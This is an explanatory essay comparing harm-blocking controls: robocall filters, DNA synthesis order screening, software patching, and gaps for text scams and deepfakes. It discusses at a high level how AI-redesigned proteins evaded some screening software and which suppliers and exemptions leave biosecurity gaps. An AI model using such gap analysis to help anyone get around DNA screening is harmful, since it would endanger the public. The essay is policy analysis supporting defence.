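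The call-blocking service Nomorobo began as an entry in an FTC competition that offered $50,000 for a way to block robocalls. The agency received 798 entries and named Nomorobo among the winners in April 2013, and the service was on sale by that October. The company now runs a honeypot of 300,000 disused phone lines, which received 75.9 million calls in 2025, or about five per line each week. According to Nomorobo's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), about 75% of these calls were sales pitches, 15% were scams and the rest were messages such as weather alerts and political calls.

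The FTC says that Nomorobo reports blocking nearly 4.1 billion calls. That is hard to reconcile with the company's annual report, which describes the 107 million calls and texts it blocked in 2025 as a record. Even if the company had blocked that many every year since its launch, the total would be about 1.3 billion. The larger figure may include calls to customers of the phone companies that offer Nomorobo's service, or 2025 may not have been a record. Either way, a count of blocked calls doesn't show how many got through, and it rises when scammers call more.

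### How many unwanted calls get through

Nomorobo says it blocked 86 million robocalls in 2025, more than 98% of the unwanted robocalls made to its customers. The company benefits from reporting a high figure, and it can count a missed call only if it later learns that the call was unwanted.

Pandit, Perdisci and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Measuring the Effectiveness of Telephony Blacklists*, got a much lower figure. They couldn't see inside the commercial filters, so they built their own from similar data, including 1.56 million FTC complaints and more than a million honeypot calls from early 2016. Each day they updated the lists with everything known up to the day before, then checked how many of the new day's calls the lists would have stopped. (One of the four researchers worked for Pindrop, which sells phone security.)

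The list built from honeypot data stopped just over 55% of the honeypot's calls on average. It could not do much better, because at least 40% of the numbers that called on any given day were new. The lists stopped 70% to 84% of calls in two campaigns, one about free cruises and one about Google business listings, whose operators kept their numbers for longer. The list built from online complaints became much less effective shortly before the April tax deadline, probably because a new wave of fake tax-office calls used new numbers.

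These results are ten years old, and the researchers warned that wide use of blocking would push scammers to change numbers more often. That seems to have happened. Nomorobo found that 74% of robocallers in 2025 displayed a number with the recipient's area code, almost twice the rate of earlier years. The company calls this spoofing, but callers can also rent local numbers, which would fit Tom Walker's finding that complaints concentrate on numbers from a few VoIP providers.

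Labelling a scam call protects people less than blocking it, because they can ignore the label. *Are You Going to Answer That?* (2020) describes an experiment in which a spam warning cut the number of calls people answered by 43%. At that rate, a filter that recognised 55% of scam calls would cut the number answered by about 24% if it labelled them and by 55% if it blocked them. The experiment also showed that scammers could undo most of the warning's benefit by displaying a number the person knew, such as a relative's or a bank's, unless the phone could verify the caller ID.

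Blocking also adds little to what scammers spend on dialling. A caller who loses 55% of calls to blocking has to dial 2.2 times as many to reach the same number of people. But Altwlkany and colleagues point out that phone companies don't charge for unanswered calls, and a blocked call never connects, so the extra dialling costs almost nothing. The main expense is new numbers, because more calls from the same number lead to more complaints about it. The rules on who can get numbers therefore affect how well the filters work.

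A call filter may greatly reduce the calls one person gets but reduce the total number of victims by less, because scammers can dial someone else. People without a filter, perhaps those with older landlines, may even get more calls.

### Wanted calls that the filters stop

Pandit and colleagues checked their lists against about 100,000 business numbers from an online directory and found ten matches, an error rate of 0.01%. People had complained online about all ten, so some may have belonged to annoying businesses, or scammers may have displayed them on caller ID.

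This is reassuring for most businesses but less so for organizations that make many calls. Most businesses in a directory make few, while a hospital's reminder service or a survey firm may phone thousands of people in a day. AAPOR (2022), the American association of opinion researchers, explains that apps typically rely on a number's call volume, online ratings and complaints, all of which can make an honest survey look like a robocall campaign. The directory test also counted numbers rather than calls, and a single wrongly listed hospital line could mean thousands of lost calls.

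No independent measurement shows how often calls are wrongly blocked. According to an FCC staff report quoted by Commsrisk, industries that make many calls estimate a much higher rate than phone companies do. The report notes that some of the calls these industries count as blocked may be ones people chose not to answer. AT&T says that its investigators call each suspicious number and that blocked callers hear a message with a toll-free number to call.

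The FCC requires companies that block calls to provide a contact for disputes and to update the caller within 24 hours. Providers must also protect emergency calls and tell the caller at once when their software blocks a call. Honest callers will use these procedures, but scammers probably won't, since disputing a block means explaining who is calling and why.

### Checking orders for DNA

For biological weapons, the closest equivalent to call blocking is screening orders at companies that make DNA. For decades, laboratories have sent these companies a *sequence*, the string of letters that specifies a piece of DNA, and the companies have made the molecule and shipped it. With screening, software first compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff confirm who the customer is and whether the order fits their work. A match can be legitimate, because vaccine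 researchers need some of the same material, so a person reviews it and decides whether to ask questions, ship or refuse.

DNA synthesis screening is attractive because AI developers have found it hard to rule out that their models could help novices make biological weapons. It applies to the physical material, so it doesn't matter whether the customer's advice came from a closed model, a modified open-weight model or a textbook.

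In most places screening began as a voluntary practice, and much of it remains one:

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | National policy of November 5, 2026, with a 340-day phase-in | Federally funded researchers, who must buy from approved suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance, published in October 2024 | Nobody, though the guidance asks suppliers and customers to screen and cooperate |
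| European Union | Screening duties in the Biotech Act that the Commission proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers, once the Act is law and its duties apply |

The American details come from *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. The US policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make their own DNA. The last requirements should apply by about October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

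The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, has long estimated that they hold about 80% of world capacity. The share of companies that screen is probably lower, because the members include some of the largest. Monrad and colleagues (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, set a target in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They evidently think the industry is still some way short of that.

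### Proteins redesigned by AI

Software that looks for known sequences can miss unfamiliar ones, just as a list of known phone numbers can miss new numbers. Genes carry the instructions for proteins, and AI design tools can propose a protein with a different sequence that may still do the same job as a known protein.

Wittmann and colleagues (2025, *Science*) used such tools to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of proteins of concern, then ran them through several of the screening programs that suppliers use. Some programs missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software makers on an update, and the updated programs caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful.

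Screening therefore depends a little on the wrongdoer's tools and will need more updates as those tools improve. But an update is much easier to spread than a correction to an open-weight model, because only a few programs needed changing and the suppliers that run them want to catch dangerous orders. The update does nothing at a supplier that never installs it or doesn't screen at all.

### Suppliers that don't screen

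These suppliers are like careless small carriers, since a customer needs only one that will ship. DNA screening is therefore only partly like call blocking. A carrier that blocks calls serves the likely victim, but a DNA supplier, like an originating provider, may be serving the person planning the harm.

Monrad and colleagues would make up for some of this with secrecy. Another of their goals for 2030 is that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. (The FCC's proposed scorecard would do the opposite for phone companies by publishing which ones do little to protect people.) Monrad and colleagues also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened orders and 90% of those recognised a dangerous one, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would still succeed 28% of the time. However, each failed attempt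 would leave a record of the buyer's name, delivery address and order, while a robocaller refused by a carrier loses almost nothing.

The new American policy affects suppliers only through their federally funded customers. Scientists with government grants are about as compliant as any group discussed here, so screening their orders will directly remove little of the danger. The policy will do more if suppliers decide to screen everybody, which might well be simpler than running two procedures. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes they will. But a supplier with no federally funded customers loses nothing by ignoring the policy.

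Regulators also can't cut off a bad DNA supplier the way the FCC cuts off a carrier, because a DNA supplier doesn't need other suppliers to deliver its parcels.

Congress could extend the duty to everyone, and suitable legislative text already exists, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The law would not reach foreign suppliers unless they wanted American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. That is plausible for large exporters but less so for small suppliers that sell only at home. Hopkins also finds that the DNA synthesis industry supports turning screening into law, whereas the phone companies' trade association told the FCC that a compulsory do-not-originate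 rule was unnecessary.

Esvelt and other critics quoted by 王 point out further gaps. The policy exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, and each supplier sees only its own orders. It applies to new benchtop DNA synthesis machines but not to those already in laboratories, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer replacements. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that people can alter organisms without ordering DNA. The government gave most of the work to its standards institute, NIST, without enough money to do it.

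Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) is similarly broad, with chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source and responding to them. These measures apply at an even later stage than a DNA order and would also help against a natural epidemic.

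### Patching software

A cyberattack usually exploits a flaw in the victim's software. Once the maker has fixed the flaw and the victim has installed the update, that attack fails no matter who tries it or which model they use.

Patching has an advantage over DNA screening because one careless company doesn't undo everyone else's work. A hospital that updates its computers protects itself against a known flaw even if the clinic next door never does, although the clinic's machines can still help attackers reach others. A spam filter likewise protects its user even if other people don't have one.

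The disadvantage of a fix is that it shows attackers where the flaw is, and the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues showed that an open-weight model can now use that information to exploit the flaw before users get the update. The dangerous period is therefore now the time between writing a fix and installing it. Software makers can shorten this period by hiding what a fix is for until the update is out and by installing updates automatically. Automatic installation also removes the need for users to act, a requirement that weakens many phone-blocking tools.

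AI also helps defenders find flaws, as the organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model showed in 2026, but each flaw they find adds to the backlog of repairs. Equipment whose maker no longer issues updates is a worse problem, because finding its flaws does not protect it and it has to be replaced.

Patching works well where someone maintains the software and installs updates quickly. But an attack can also begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee, and then there may be no software flaw to patch.

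### Harms with little or no last step

How much these controls can achieve depends on whether a harm has to pass through someone who can refuse.

| Harm | Last step | Who can refuse | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scam calls | Delivery of the call | Carrier or blocking app | New and genuine numbers |
| Biological attack | An order for DNA, if the method needs one | DNA supplier | Suppliers that don't screen, older machines |
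| Cyberattack through a known flaw | Use of the flaw | Software maker and user, by updating | Late or missing updates |
| Text scams | Delivery, then payment | Carrier for ordinary texts, then bank | Messaging apps |
| Sexual deepfakes posted online | Publication | Platform | Victims who don't know |
| Sexual deepfakes kept private | None | Nobody | Everything |

Text fraud has weaker controls than phone fraud. Carriers must apply do-not-originate lists to ordinary text messages, but, according to the Congressional Research Service, the rule doesn't cover services such as iMessage and WhatsApp. Texts also have no equivalent of signed caller ID or the FCC's database of providers. Automated texts grew from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023.

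Better call filtering may have moved some fraud to texts, where a language model's fluent writing is also more useful. The share of scams among calls to Nomorobo's honeypot fell from over 20% in 2024 to about 15% in 2025, and Nomorobo thinks the rise of scam texts is one explanation. More than half of the unwanted texts it blocked in 2025 were scams. Victims may lose less money to text scams. FTC figures cited by Altwlkany and colleagues put the median reported loss in 2025 at $1,000 for scams that began with a text and $1,835 for those that began with a call.

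Many text scams still need a bank transfer or card payment, so a bank can sometimes stop a scam the carrier missed. Banks have less evidence of fraud when victims approve the payment themselves, and little chance of recovering money sent as cryptocurrency or gift cards.

When someone makes a sexual image on their own computer and shows it to nobody, there is no delivery for a company to block. The only chance to prevent this harm comes before the person has the model, when a developer chooses its training data or a hosting site decides which models to offer.
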